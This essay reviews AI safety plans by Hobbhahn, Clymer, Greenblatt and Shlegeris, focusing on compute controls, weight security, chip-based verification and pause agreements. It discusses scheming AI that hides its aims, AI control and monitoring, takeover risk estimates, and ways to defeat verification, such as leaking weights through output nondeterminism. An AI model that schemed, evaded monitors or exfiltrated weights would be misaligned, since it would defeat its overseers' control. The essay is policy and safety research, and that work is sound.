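Hobbhahn's first goal is security at level SL4 or higher by the time an AI can replace a top researcher. SL4 comes from a RAND report that grades the protection of model weights from SL1 to SL5. Roughly, a company at SL3 can resist criminal gangs and ordinary insiders. At SL4 it can resist most routine operations by the states with the most capable hackers, and at SL5 most of their top-priority operations. Hobbhahn argues that without this protection, most other safety work loses much of its value, because nobody can guarantee that the safeguards are in use.

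He wants the same protection for the company's algorithmic secrets. The post comes closest to a compute control in its proposal to prevent anyone inside the company from running large, unmonitored training jobs on the model, which would require the company to track how its own chips are used.

One commenter pointed out that a company at SL4 should still expect to lose its weights to a top state attacker that prioritized stealing them, as a rival state might well do with the first AGI. Hobbhahn thinks implementing everything SL5 requires within two or three years is probably impossible, and he asks for triage. Even SL4 was a long way off, and another commenter inferred from Google's safety framework that the company had not yet reached SL3.

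The second goal is that the first AI to greatly speed up research, perhaps tenfold, is not "successfully scheming". A scheming AI hides its aims from its developers while appearing to cooperate. Hobbhahn could accept an AI whose scheming fails because its developers detect it or their safeguards stop it.

If a company meets both goals, Hobbhahn broadly expects there to be one AGI project, or a small number of them, almost certainly in the United States, with the government and military helping to protect it. The public would have no access to the company's best models. The company would use them mostly for safety research, doing a hundred years' worth of human work in less than a year, and then use the results to align and secure the next system. Hobbhahn calls this a minimal stable solution and would prefer the world to be better prepared.

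An AI would have to work four hundred times as fast as humans to finish a hundred years of research within a three-month delay. At a hundred times human speed, the research would take one year, and at ten times, ten years. With anything less than a four-hundredfold speed-up, the company would have to extend the delay or start on the next system with much less research done. Hobbhahn admits that his plan is inconsistent in several ways. For example, he says a company unwilling to pause for more than three months may also refuse to pay extra for models with readable reasoning, which the plan requires it to do.

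### What goes in each layer

Hobbhahn considers the first layer absolutely required. The second still reduces the risk substantially, but he gives it lower priority.

| Layer | Measure | What Hobbhahn asks for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Readable reasoning | Models that write out their real reasons in words people can follow, even if this doubles the cost of ordinary uses and multiplies that of high-stakes uses by five |
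| 1 | Monitoring | A full team at every company to build automatic monitors of what models think and do, with priority for AI agents working inside the company |
| 1 | AI control | About a hundred times as much work as Redwood Research has been doing, applied to the best models |
| 1 | Understanding scheming | Better ways to detect it, and evidence of how often it happens, for instance from 100 million real responses |
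| 1 | Evaluations | Tests of what models can do, what they tend to do, and whether the monitors and safeguards work |
| 1 | Security | Protection of weights and secrets, with the company's security team getting each new model about three months before customers do |
| 2 | Near-term alignment | Improvements to current training methods, so that models stay open to correction |
| 2 | Fundamental research | Continued work on interpretability and on supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors |
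| 2 | Openness about plans | Explaining the company's safety plan to its own decision-makers first, then to outside experts, then to the public |
| 2 | Safety culture | Leaders who agree on what evidence would make them pause, and who look for it |

If people can read a model's reasoning and it reflects why the model acts, Hobbhahn's main defence is monitoring, with AI control as the backup. Otherwise, he reverses the two. Either way, the plan's first layer tries to catch or contain a bad model, and most of the work on making a good one is in the second layer.

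Hobbhahn puts fundamental alignment research in the second layer. He likes the work, but thinks that figuring out the fundamentals first is too risky with two or three years left. He assumes that interpretability and similar fields will improve but won't produce a breakthrough strong enough to rely on. His short timelines therefore count against any work that takes long to mature, including much of alignment as well as governance.

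Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, liked the plan but objected to the claim that every part of the first layer is necessary. He imagined a company that keeps its models' reasoning readable and monitors it, but has no second line of defence. Taken literally, the post implies that this company would very likely cause a catastrophe. Shah thought these two measures would very likely be enough to keep the first research-accelerating AI from scheming successfully. He also thought things could turn out well without SL4, even if only by luck. Hobbhahn conceded the point and replied that it would be more accurate to say that leaving out one of these measures raises the risk clearly above what he or humanity should accept, even if that risk is far below 100 percent.

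The concession also affects compute controls. If the first layer were strictly necessary, a planner could put off everything else until it was complete. But if each of its measures removes some risk and has some downsides, the planner has to weigh them against anything else that removes risk, and needs a separate argument for leaving any of those alternatives out.

### Why compute controls drop out

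The post never discusses compute controls, so it gives no explicit reason for leaving them out. Its assumptions suggest the following argument:

1. An AI that can replace a top researcher may exist within two or three years.
2. Governments will make no major changes in that time. They may turn some voluntary commitments into law and require outside audits, but there will be no major treaty and no large new law in the United States or Britain.
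3. No developer will stop racing, and even a cooperative one will accept a delay of only about three months.
4. A plan should therefore include only measures that companies will adopt themselves, in that time and at that price.
5. Compute controls need a government, or an agreement between rivals.

Hobbhahn states the first three premises, the fourth describes how he selects his measures, and the reader has to supply the fifth. The fifth premise is true of licensing and agreed caps, but the argument works poorly for export controls. The United States already had export controls when he wrote, so a plan that assumes no change in governance assumes that they continue. The government can also tighten them without a treaty or a new law, and restricting Chinese developers doesn't use up any of an American company's three months.

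The second premise also rules out less than it seems to. Hobbhahn assumes that governments won't constrain the developers, but he hopes they will help protect them. In his scenario, the American government and military are protecting the leading project, which would be a considerable change from January 2025.

The plan may leave out export controls because a company that will wait three months at most doesn't need to be a year ahead. But it would need a longer lead if the hundred years of safety research took most of a year. A commenter asked what would happen in the meantime, pointing out that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model roughly comparable to OpenAI's o1 nine weeks after o1 came out, probably without stealing anything. If that gap is typical, the first company to have an aligned AGI has about nine weeks to make sure that nobody else builds an unsafe one. Hobbhahn's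 plan stops just before this stage, which is Karnofsky's deployment problem and the point at which compute controls would be most useful.

The argument above supports a prediction about what will happen, not the claim that compute controls wouldn't help. People may still have reason to work for them, because a measure's chances of being adopted depend partly on how many people work for it.

### The plan that relies on governments

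A commenter called Akash raised this last problem. Akash thought it reasonable to assume that governments would not react in time, but pointed out that the assumption leaves out of "the plan" all work that might make the American government more likely to get involved, or to act sensibly if it did. Akash proposed calling what Hobbhahn had written, more precisely, a short-timeline plan for the case where governments stay out and technical tools are the main ones available.

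Akash listed what a plan might contain for the opposite case, in which the technical tools are insufficient and the government has to supervise AI development, restrain the race and greatly improve security. Researchers would demonstrate dangerous capabilities to officials. They would also choose the people best suited to explain misalignment to senior policymakers and have them rehearse. Companies that had fallen far behind would decide in advance whether to merge with the leader, assist it or make sacrifices in a joint push for government action. Governments would prepare to detect and handle emergencies. Somebody would also prepare proposals in case governments suddenly became much more worried, including designs for a state-led or international AI project and methods for verifying compliance with domestic or international rules.

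Compute controls would fit under that last item. They need preparation because officials who want to limit training within months can't wait years for someone to invent a way to verify the limit. Another commenter thought that if government involvement and public concern rose suddenly, the United States and China might conclude a treaty in a few weeks to a year. That timeline is very optimistic for any treaty, and it would be unachievable for one whose inspection methods did not yet exist. A third suggested that AI would make such methods more feasible by making technical labour cheap.

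Akash also doubted that anyone could confidently predict what the US government would do. A new administration was about to take office under a president who was harder to predict than most. ChatGPT had drawn the government into AI more than many people had foreseen, and real incidents or convincing demonstrations might have a similar effect. The government had suddenly taken up other security issues before, as with the Patriot Act after the September 11 attacks.

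Hobbhahn did not defend his assumption against any of this. He welcomed a government-led version, and added only that writing his post had helped him set priorities and that a similar exercise focused mainly on governance might do the same for people who work on it. So his ranking applies to technical measures at companies, and it gives very little indication of how he would divide money or people between those measures and work on governments.

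### Planning for a situation that nobody should accept

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, whom Hobbhahn thanks for comments, had run into the same difficulty two years earlier, in a 2023 talk about how he would try to align very powerful AI if it arrived soon. He borrowed heavily from Karnofsky's deployment scenario, including the imaginary company Magma and its dilemma over whether to act or hold back. Shlegeris said he thought of his job as making a period of one or two years go well, during which AI would shift from not mattering very much to transforming the economy.

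His proposals were mostly simple. The company would use AI to help people judge the output of other AI systems. It would also give a model fake opportunities to seize power and watch what it did. Shlegeris compared this to a version of King Lear in which Lear pretends to hand over his kingdom and watches his daughters for a week before actually doing it.

Compute controls had a small role in the talk, as something that AI might help to build. If governments wanted to ban training models above a certain size until they had passed alignment tests, they would need a technical way to ensure that nobody had enough compute to do it anyway. Shlegeris suggested that Magma's AI systems could work on this. Karnofsky had also put alignment first and monitoring rivals later.

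When Shlegeris published the talk, he added that its tone now seemed to him far too relaxed. He estimated a roughly 10 to 20 percent chance of an AI takeover if companies followed this kind of plan and deployed transformative AI within ten years, and he called that risk totally unacceptable. He thought the plan made sense only for developers already in dire circumstances, which would themselves be "a massive failure of societal coordination". He had described it anyway because he saw his job as helping developers make the best of whatever situation they were in, and he left it to others to prevent that situation.

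This division of labour is sensible, provided readers don't mistake one person's share of the work for a view about how much everyone should do. Shlegeris himself had come to think that people worried about takeover should perhaps aim for enough coordination to reduce the risk to about 1 percent. He thought developers could do this mainly by slowing down at the end, so that AI took a decade to automate research instead of a year, and by demanding much better arguments that their systems were safe.

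Hobbhahn's figures imply that a low probability of coordination is a poor reason to ignore it. If the risk is 15 percent without coordination and 1 percent with it, each percentage point that someone's work adds to the chance of coordination lowers the total risk by 0.14 points, whether the chance rises from 3 to 4 percent or from 50 to 51. The starting point matters only because a chance of 3 percent may be harder to raise. A planner who wants to dismiss compute controls because coordination is unlikely has to argue that it is harder, which Hobbhahn does not do in his post.

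### The assumptions two years later

Hobbhahn's second premise has held up fairly well for treaties and legislation. By the end of 2026, some jurisdictions had turned the companies' voluntary safety frameworks into legal duties, which he had allowed for, and there was nothing like the major treaty he had ruled out.

Chip rules have been much less stable. Later in the month that Hobbhahn published his plan, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips under a worldwide tiered system and put new controls on some model weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) loosened policy further by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licences to export certain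 chips to China.

The November 2026 rule on remote access, by contrast, does limit compute. As Morrison Foerster explains, the "significant" compute that triggers the licence requirement is anything above 12 million units of "total processing performance". This unit is roughly a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 of them. Running at full speed, they would take more than four years to reach the 10<sup>26</sup> operations of the old American reporting threshold. Linked data centres count as one, which makes it harder to get around the rule by spreading the work over several sites.

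The government also moved quickly, filing the rule for public inspection on 16 November and putting it into force on the 19th, before taking public comments. Data centres that already served such customers had 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also added licence requirements for exports to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries where officials feared that chips would be diverted, and it formally removed the unenforced controls on model weights.

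Two or three years is more than enough time for one government to restrict chips, although a restriction that officials can impose in three days is also easy to withdraw. This restriction is compatible with a world where nobody stops racing. BIS presents it as a way to stop foreign companies from getting around existing restrictions while the United States keeps its lead. It slows Chinese developers but does not limit what OpenAI and Anthropic can train. For Hobbhahn's plan, this means the first AGI project is somewhat more likely to be American and will have more time if it chooses to use it.

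The British government's proposal has wider aims and no limit on compute. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the UK Prime Minister's Office, announces that Andy Burnham will use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" based on four principles. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks. AI should serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of bad actors. The third principle could lead to inspections, and Burnham suggested that the experts might work inside the companies, but they would check how a company manages risk, not how many chips it has.

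Some of what Akash thought might change governments' minds had happened by then. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) contains the transcript of the parliamentary hearing where Burnham set out the principles. He said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined, and that people at the leading AI companies had told him intervention was needed. As prime minister, Burnham was alarmed enough to make AI the first item of his G20 presidency, but he has so far asked for transparency and outside checks, which he hopes to agree in the year Hobbhahn expected AGI, so this is weak evidence against the second premise.

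Two proposals from OpenAI give more reason to doubt the third assumption, that nobody will stop racing. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Jakub Pachocki proposed limits for the whole industry, with perplexity as the shared measure. A week later, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They want AI companies to agree on how capable superintelligent systems may become, and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

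These would limit capability, however much compute a developer used to reach it. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub>, ..., *p*<sub>N</sub>, its perplexity is (*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × ... × *p*<sub>N</sub>)<sup>−1/N</sup>. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8, as if it were picking at random from eight words each time. Better models have lower perplexity, so the agreed limit would be a minimum. Unlike a cap on training operations, it would not become outdated when somebody found a more efficient algorithm. But inspectors can measure perplexity only if the developer gives them access to the model, whereas they can count the chips in a data centre from the outside. A developer could also hide its best model.

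Perplexity also measures only part of what makes a model useful or dangerous. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error on tasks, can make the model more capable without making it better at predicting text. A limit on perplexity alone might therefore push companies towards reinforcement learning.

Both proposals are for limits that the companies would share, and neither is an offer to stop alone, so in that sense they are consistent with Hobbhahn's third premise. But a developer that refuses to slow down alone may be willing to if its rivals do too and it can check that they have. The premise doesn't distinguish between these two attitudes. If companies are willing to slow down together, they may lack a way to check on each other. A planner who leaves out compute controls because nobody will stop would then be leaving out one of the things that could change companies'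 minds.

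## A coordinated pause as the preferred outcome: Clymer's plan for a developer

Magma, the imaginary company in Joshua Clymer's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks*, closely resembles a developer that would slow down if its rivals did and if it could check on them. Its single aim is to prevent AI systems, or the people who control them, from disempowering democratic governments. Clymer complains that some existing plans are so practical that they dismiss measures that may prove essential, such as international governance. He prefers a long coordinated pause to any other outcome, but he devotes only one line of a list to checking that everyone keeps to it.

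### What Magma expects

Magma starts 2025 within a few months of the leading developers. Clymer assumes that AI will be able to automate AI research and development within three years. He finds it plausible that vastly superhuman AI will follow within another year through better software alone. He doesn't know how hard it will be to make such systems safe. An immediate halt is most attractive if safety is very hard, so he treats this uncertainty as a reason not to rely entirely on one.

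The plan runs until Magma reaches one of three outcomes:

- Human researcher obsolescence: Magma hands its work to AI systems that are at least as trustworthy and capable as its staff, including in wisdom and foresight. It doesn't have to align superhuman AI itself, only to build a researcher that will finish the job as well as people would have.
- A long coordinated pause: the leading developers stop together for more than about four months.
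- Self-destruction: Magma slows down alone and lets the others overtake it.

If a successful pause is plausible, Magma should always choose it. Otherwise, it should continue to full automation if it is keeping up with the leaders, and drop out if they are about to leave it decisively behind. Clymer holds the last two rules only weakly.

Until then, Magma tries to reduce the risk from its own AI and from other developers' AI, and to gain access to more powerful systems that can help with both. To reduce the risk from others, it can keep dangerous AI from spreading, make safety methods less resource-intensive, persuade developers and governments to use them, or strengthen society's defences. All these efforts draw on the same staff, money and chips.

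### The period before AI speeds up research

Clymer's most definite advice covers the period before AI makes AI software research about three times as fast as it was with 2024 systems. He calls this threshold fairly arbitrary, and guesses that AI progress as a whole would then be only about 1.5 times as fast. During this period, he recommends three heuristics:

1. Scale AI capabilities aggressively, giving up no more than about 5 percent of the company's speed for safety.
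2. Spend most safety resources on preparing for later, more dangerous systems.
3. Prepare first by raising awareness of the risks, then by getting ready to draw safety research from AI, then by building extreme security.

Clymer argues that Magma should move fast at first because early systems pose little extreme danger and other developers would not slow down just because Magma did. Moving fast brings Magma better AI labour, more convincing demonstrations of risk, and more money, compute and influence. Later, extra capability increases the danger faster than it increases these benefits, so Magma may want to spend everything it has on safety, "including their literal chips". Bowman also treats compute as necessary for a careful developer, but Clymer expects that the developer should eventually stop using it to keep up with competitors.

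### What eight months of AI help is worth

Clymer ranks AI-assisted research so high because, if timelines are short, he expects most safety progress to happen in the final years, when human researchers have AI to help them. If AI makes research ten times as fast for eight months, researchers get 80 months of work done, or six years and eight months, which he rounds down to six years.

The result depends on speeding up nearly everything. Suppose nine tenths of the work goes ten times as fast, while the remaining tenth, such as waiting for long experiments, takes as long as before. A project then needs 0.1 + 0.9/10 = 0.19 of its original time, so research is only about 5.3 times as fast, and developers get three and a half years of work done in eight months. Clymer also thinks developers who suddenly had powerful AI assistance would waste much of it, because very few people have thought deeply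 about how to judge safety research. He therefore wants Magma to improve its evaluation and oversight methods in advance.

The same arithmetic gives the amount of safety research that a pause would add:

| Length of pause | Human researchers alone | AI speeds up all the work tenfold | AI speeds up nine tenths of it tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 3 years 4 months | 1 year 9 months |
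| 8 months | 8 months | 6 years 8 months | 3 years 6 months |
| 3 years | 3 years | 30 years | About 16 years |

Without AI assistance, a pause would have to last 80 months to produce as much safety progress as Clymer's eight months with it. This favours pausing late. But AI that speeds up safety research will probably speed up capabilities research too, so 80 months of safety progress may come with 80 months of progress towards more dangerous systems. A pause can stop capabilities research while safety research continues, which AI assistance alone cannot do.

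It can only do so if it leaves the AI researchers running. Joe Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), points out that a pause meant for automated alignment research has to allow enough compute and access to sufficiently capable models for that research. A treaty that switched off the large data centres would leave only the second column of the table. Inspectors could easily check compliance with such a treaty, since an idle data centre uses little power. If the treaty allowed safety research, they would also have to distinguish that research from forbidden work on the same chips.

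One commenter on Clymer's post wanted the pause to begin just before AI could outperform top human experts, when it might be making alignment research a little more than three times as fast. At exactly three times the usual speed, developers would do two years of research in eight months. That is more than four years less than in Clymer's example, but they would not yet have built the more dangerous system.

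### How verification would score

Besides verification, Clymer suggests that developers agree in advance on what should trigger a slowdown. Neither is among his top preparations, which include publishing investigations of misalignment, improving AI control and the tests for it, doing security research, and lobbying for government help with security. He chose these by giving a long list of measures tentative scores on three criteria: how much safety a measure provides for the resources it takes, how much other developers can use it, and how much it benefits from early action.

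Compute verification is likely to be useful to other developers. Clymer wants security measures to be easy to export to other companies because thieves can steal AI from whichever company protects it worst. Verification depends even more on other developers accepting it, since an inspection method that only Magma accepts can't support an agreement.

It should also do well on early action. Baker and colleagues conclude that people will probably be able to evade the technical methods until substantial research has been done. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), such research can reduce the cost and security worries of later agreements. Clymer similarly expects that the political will to require strict security measures may appear less than two years before AI becomes extremely dangerous, so he particularly values research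 on how to retrofit them quickly. The same reasoning applies to inspections.

The main argument against starting early is that AI could do the work later. Greenblatt proposed in his comment on *The Checklist* that vast amounts of AI labour could make monitoring cheaper, and Clymer devotes little preparation to defensive technology for much the same reason. The argument is more convincing for software than for equipment that somebody has to manufacture and install, and that a suspicious government will want to test before trusting.

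Safety for the cost is the hardest score to estimate. Verification adds almost no safety if no pause follows, and Clymer thought political will was likely to be low. This may be why verification ranks below his favourites, although he doesn't say so. But whether a pause is plausible depends partly on verification. Carlsmith gives an example in which a country expects a 50 percent risk of extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. The country prefers to race if its rival is racing. If the rival is holding back, racing would raise the risk from 10 to 50 percent, so the country may well prefer to hold back too. Each side's choice depends on what it believes the other is doing, and inspections can change that belief.

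Carlsmith adds that the example breaks down when a government doesn't believe in the danger, because that government will race whatever its rival does. Inspections can't change that, which is a good reason for Clymer to put awareness first. It is a weaker reason to rank verification below his other top priorities, because governments that become convinced of the danger will still have to negotiate with each other.

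The plans may differ partly because they are written for different readers. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a plan for bringing AI development into one project, includes a dedicated verification project among its main recommendations and suggests building regulatory controls into AI chips. A centralized project would be closer than Magma to the governments that would sign an agreement. But Magma could also contribute, since Baker and colleagues name voluntary commitments by companies as one way to start pilot programmes.

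### Chips as security hardware

Chips do appear at the top of Clymer's list, as a way to protect model weights. He wants Magma to negotiate with manufacturers for trusted execution environments, which keep data inside a protected part of the processor so that even somebody who controls the rest of the machine can't read it. He also wants chips that run only code with an approved digital signature. Neither works if somebody has tampered with the chip on its way to the data centre, so Magma may have to work with governments and suppliers to check chips along the supply chain.

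Clymer also suggests hardware that limits how much data can leave a data centre. This depends on weights being very large files, unlike the emails or source code that defenders usually protect, as Greenblatt explains in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024). If a data centre could send out no more than 10 gigabytes a day, a thief would need at least 100 days to extract a one-terabyte model, even with complete control of the machines inside.

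*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns similar ideas into draft requirements for the highest of RAND's security levels. The developer would keep the weights in enclaves, each inside a single building, that run only tested and signed code and physically limit outgoing data. Anything above the limit would have to travel on encrypted physical media, which might prevent developers from training one model across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues warn that hardware security features take years to develop and that customers must approach chip makers during chip design. They want AI companies to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. Clymer's deadline for automated AI research is January 2028, so his emphasis on an early start looks right.

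Protecting a finished model is easier. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes facilities for running trained models, with one-way data links, and concludes that proven technology is enough to build them now.

### Whether a rival could trust the same chips

These features could also help to verify a pause. Baker and colleagues describe how secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software, could ensure that every chip keeps a signed record of its work. An inspector could then check which code and data had produced a model. Confidential computing, the broader technology behind trusted execution environments, could let the inspector test the model without seeing its weights and keep the developer from seeing or altering the test. The UK's AI Security Institute has run a pilot of such confidential tests with Anthropic and OpenMined. A more ambitious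 design would prevent the chip from running forbidden work.

Using chips to verify an agreement between rivals is difficult because the party under suspicion owns the chips. Magma wants its chips to resist thieves and will help guard them, but a government that plans to cheat wants its chips to fail as inspection devices and can take them apart in private. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), assume that states may spend billions of dollars to defeat verification. Commercial chip makers do not design for this, and Thiergart and colleagues note that the chip makers' threat models leave out physical attacks altogether. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), likewise warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states.

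Baker and colleagues give several reasons for doubt. Researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies, and in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop defeated Intel's Trusted Platform Module. Manufacturers usually can't repair a flaw in the hardware after production, and replacing four million Nvidia H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Chinese inspectors would also have to trust chips that an American company designed.

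The tamper protection that Thiergart and colleagues want would remove some of these weaknesses, but it wouldn't settle who approves the software. Normally the chip's maker does, though Baker and colleagues suggest that an inspector might do so instead. But a developer that relies on signed code to protect its weights will be very reluctant to let a foreign government decide what its chips may run. The developer may therefore have to choose between the two purposes, even though the same feature can serve both in principle.

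The limit on outgoing data looks easier to adapt, because the equipment can sit outside the chips. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device for every cable between a data centre and the outside world. It works as follows:

1. The device overwrites the parts of each data packet's header where a sender could hide a message, using random numbers that both sides generate together. It releases packets on a fixed schedule so that nobody can signal through their timing.
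2. It computes a hash of the contents, a short fingerprint that changes if the data does, and sends only the hash to the inspector. The developer stores the data.
3. Later, the inspector picks hashes at random. The developer has to submit the matching data to a secure facility, which reruns the declared work to see whether it produces the same output.

If the developer has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of catching it, however much data has passed through. Simple optical splitters copy the light in the cables, so each side can monitor what the other's equipment sends without relying on a processor that both trust. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. Clymer might have given this kind of research a higher score for safety relative to cost.

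The design still has a large security gap. A model's output can vary slightly between runs, so the checks have to tolerate small differences, and a cheater can hide data in those differences. In the worst case, a fully used cluster of 200,000 chips could leak about 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Cankaya and colleagues think making the outputs exactly repeatable could close most of this gap.

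A more serious limitation for Clymer's scenario is that the device records only what enters or leaves the building. A developer that broke a pause to automate its own research could train the forbidden model inside and keep it there. Inspectors would need other methods to learn what the chips were computing and to find undeclared data centres. Even those methods might not be enough if advances in software alone can produce superhuman AI. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that a lasting halt has to cover algorithms and data as well as compute.

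### Dropping out in protest

If no pause is achievable, Clymer's advice depends on Magma's position in the race. If Magma is level with the leaders, it can keep acquiring compute and doing useful safety research, and it can still drop out later. If it is six months behind, a reckless leader may be about to fully automate research, which would leave Magma only a few months to influence what happens. Magma might then stop all capabilities work, move its chips and staff to safety, and campaign for government intervention. Clymer thinks giving up the race would make the campaign more credible, because officials might otherwise suspect a trailing company of trying to slow the leader down.

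One commenter expected the other companies to respond to a shutdown with confusion or pity and keep going. The commenter thought they would ignore Anthropic, xAI or DeepSeek. But if the leader, which the commenter took to be OpenAI, announced that its AI had done something extremely dangerous, shut down, and asked the other companies not to train any model above a stated amount of compute, the commenter thought there might be a 15 percent chance that the other important actors would listen. The commenter wondered, unhappily, whether this meant helping the company most likely to make such a gesture get ahead.

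This is a serious problem for Clymer's rule, under which the companies with the least influence make the sacrifice. Those companies also give up the least, since they were about to lose anyway, and a small sacrifice is a weak signal. Clymer would presumably reply that a leader has more to lose by dropping out, but that doesn't make a trailing company's gesture any more effective.

Another commenter answered that instead of shutting down entirely, Magma should spend its remaining assets on lobbying and safety research, which might greatly increase total spending on safety even if no rival stopped. This commenter also thought a complete shutdown had a decent but not comfortingly large chance of frightening governments or other companies into taking the risk seriously. Carlsmith likewise sees value in a company that drops out and shares its safety research, but the companies still racing would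 continue to create the danger it dropped out to avoid.

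## Compute controls by level of political will: Greenblatt's Plans A to E

Clymer advises his hypothetical company to join a pause if one looks plausible and to do something else if it doesn't. In October 2025, Ryan Greenblatt sorted possible futures by level of political will and wrote a separate plan for each, describing what people worried about a takeover by misaligned AI could do to prevent it. Compute controls are essential when political will is highest and mostly out of reach when it is lowest, so their priority in a plan depends largely on how much political will the planner expects.

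### Five levels of will

| Plan | Who has to act | Time gained for safety work | What happens in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | About ten years | Heavy investment in safety, while AI becomes more capable slowly and under control |
| B | The US government | One to three years | A focused safety effort, using the lead that the government has secured |
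| C | The leading AI company | Two to nine months | Alignment work, then a fast and possibly "janky" handover to AI systems |
| D | A small team inside a company | Little | The team uses a limited amount of compute to reduce risk, get research out of AI and prepare a plausibly safe handover |
| E | Almost nobody | None | Worried people try to create some political will |

The handover in Plans C and D resembles Clymer's "human researcher obsolescence".

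Greenblatt estimated the risk of an AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A, which involves a strong international agreement, and 75 percent under Plan E. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), an essay by the head of the think tank CeSIA, gives his estimate for Plan D as about 45 percent and reports that he has since raised his estimate for Plan A to about 19 percent. These figures are one researcher's judgments and can't be checked against past cases.

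In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, a conversation with Shlegeris, Greenblatt put the overall chance of a misaligned takeover at about 35 percent. That is lower than his 45 percent for Plan D, so he must give the better plans a fair chance of happening. Even if they all carried only Plan A's original 7 percent risk, they would need a combined probability of at least 26 percent to bring the average down from 45 to 35, because (45 − 35) / (45 − 7) = 0.26. With Plan A at 19 percent, they would need at least 38 percent. He gave these figures on different occasions, so the calculation is only a rough check.

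Greenblatt nevertheless concludes that most effort should go into Plans C and D. He emphasises the staff and leaders of AI companies, who have few compute controls available to them.

### Where chips come into each plan

Plan A needs an agreement that holds for about a decade, during which any signatory could gain a great deal by cheating. Governments would have to know roughly how many advanced chips each side had and whether anyone was using them for forbidden training. The plan therefore requires chip registration, inspections and caps.

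In Plan B, the American government can act without its rivals' consent, and export controls are the obvious way to limit their compute. If effective compute grows fourfold a year, Carl Shulman's rate, export controls would have to hold rivals to a quarter of America's effective compute for a one-year lead and a sixty-fourth for a three-year lead. Plan C's lead of two to nine months corresponds to the leading company having about 1.3 to 2.8 times as much effective compute as the next. A better algorithm or a larger budget could produce a gap of that size, but keeping a whole country at a sixty-fourth would be extremely hard. If AI sped up research until effective compute grew sixteenfold a year, even a sixty-fourfold gap would give a lead of only eighteen months.

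Greenblatt and five co-authors revised the scale in 2026 for the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that develops Plan A in detail. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide for business readers, summarises the changes. Plan B now involves sabotaging China's AI projects by cyberattack or physical force. In C+, a new level between B and C, the government avoids sabotage and buys time with domestic regulation and measures such as export controls.

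Eli Lifland, one of the co-authors, estimated the chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover if the United States attempted each plan from early 2029. He put it at 25 percent for Plan D, 40 for C, 45 for C+, 50 for B and 72 for A. He has little confidence in the exact numbers, but he is confident that A is substantially better than B, C or D. By his estimates, the export controls and domestic regulation in C+ together add only five percentage points to Plan C's chance, whereas the verified agreement in A adds 32. Compute controls that one government can impose therefore look much less valuable than those that would support an agreement, but they also look more achievable, since the five authors who gave odds put C+ at 8 to 25 percent and A at 3 to 15.

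### Ten people and their share of the chips

Plan D started as a scenario in *Ten people on the inside* (Shlegeris, 2025), which Greenblatt's colleague Buck Shlegeris published on 27 January 2025, two days before Clymer published his plan. In the scenario, ten employees of an AI company are seriously worried about misalignment, while the company talks about the danger but does little about it. Shlegeris had developed many of the ideas in conversation with Greenblatt.

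Shlegeris contrasts this company with one that follows the standard people usually have in mind when they discuss safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe). That company would want less than a 1 percent chance that its AI escapes in the first year of deployment, and less than 5 percent even if the AI tries hard to defeat the safeguards. Shlegeris doubts that competition will let developers be that cautious. He finds it "scarily plausible" that the ten employees will be all there is, and he thinks too much planning assumes a responsible developer with a substantial lead.

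Like a responsible company, the ten can collect evidence of risk, install safeguards and work on making AI trustworthy. But they have little influence, so their safeguards must use few resources and not get in anyone's way. If a safeguard makes another team's work harder, the company will remove it. Shlegeris likes AI control partly because one team can often handle most of the complexity itself.

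Compute matters in this scenario as the team's budget, which *Ten people on the inside* puts at perhaps 3 percent of the company's total. Several commenters thought this far too generous. One commenter explained that ten people out of about a thousand researchers is 1 percent, and that they had argued for more because much of what the team wants, such as monitoring how staff use the models, would also make sense to colleagues who don't share its worries. Rohin Shah also started from 1 percent but guessed 0.3 percent, arguing that safety work needs less compute than capabilities work and that the company would value it less. At a company with 100,000 chips, the team would get 3,000 chips at 3 percent and 300 at 0.3 percent. Another commenter thought 3 percent was probably more than the share OpenAI had promised its own superintelligence team and then withdrawn.

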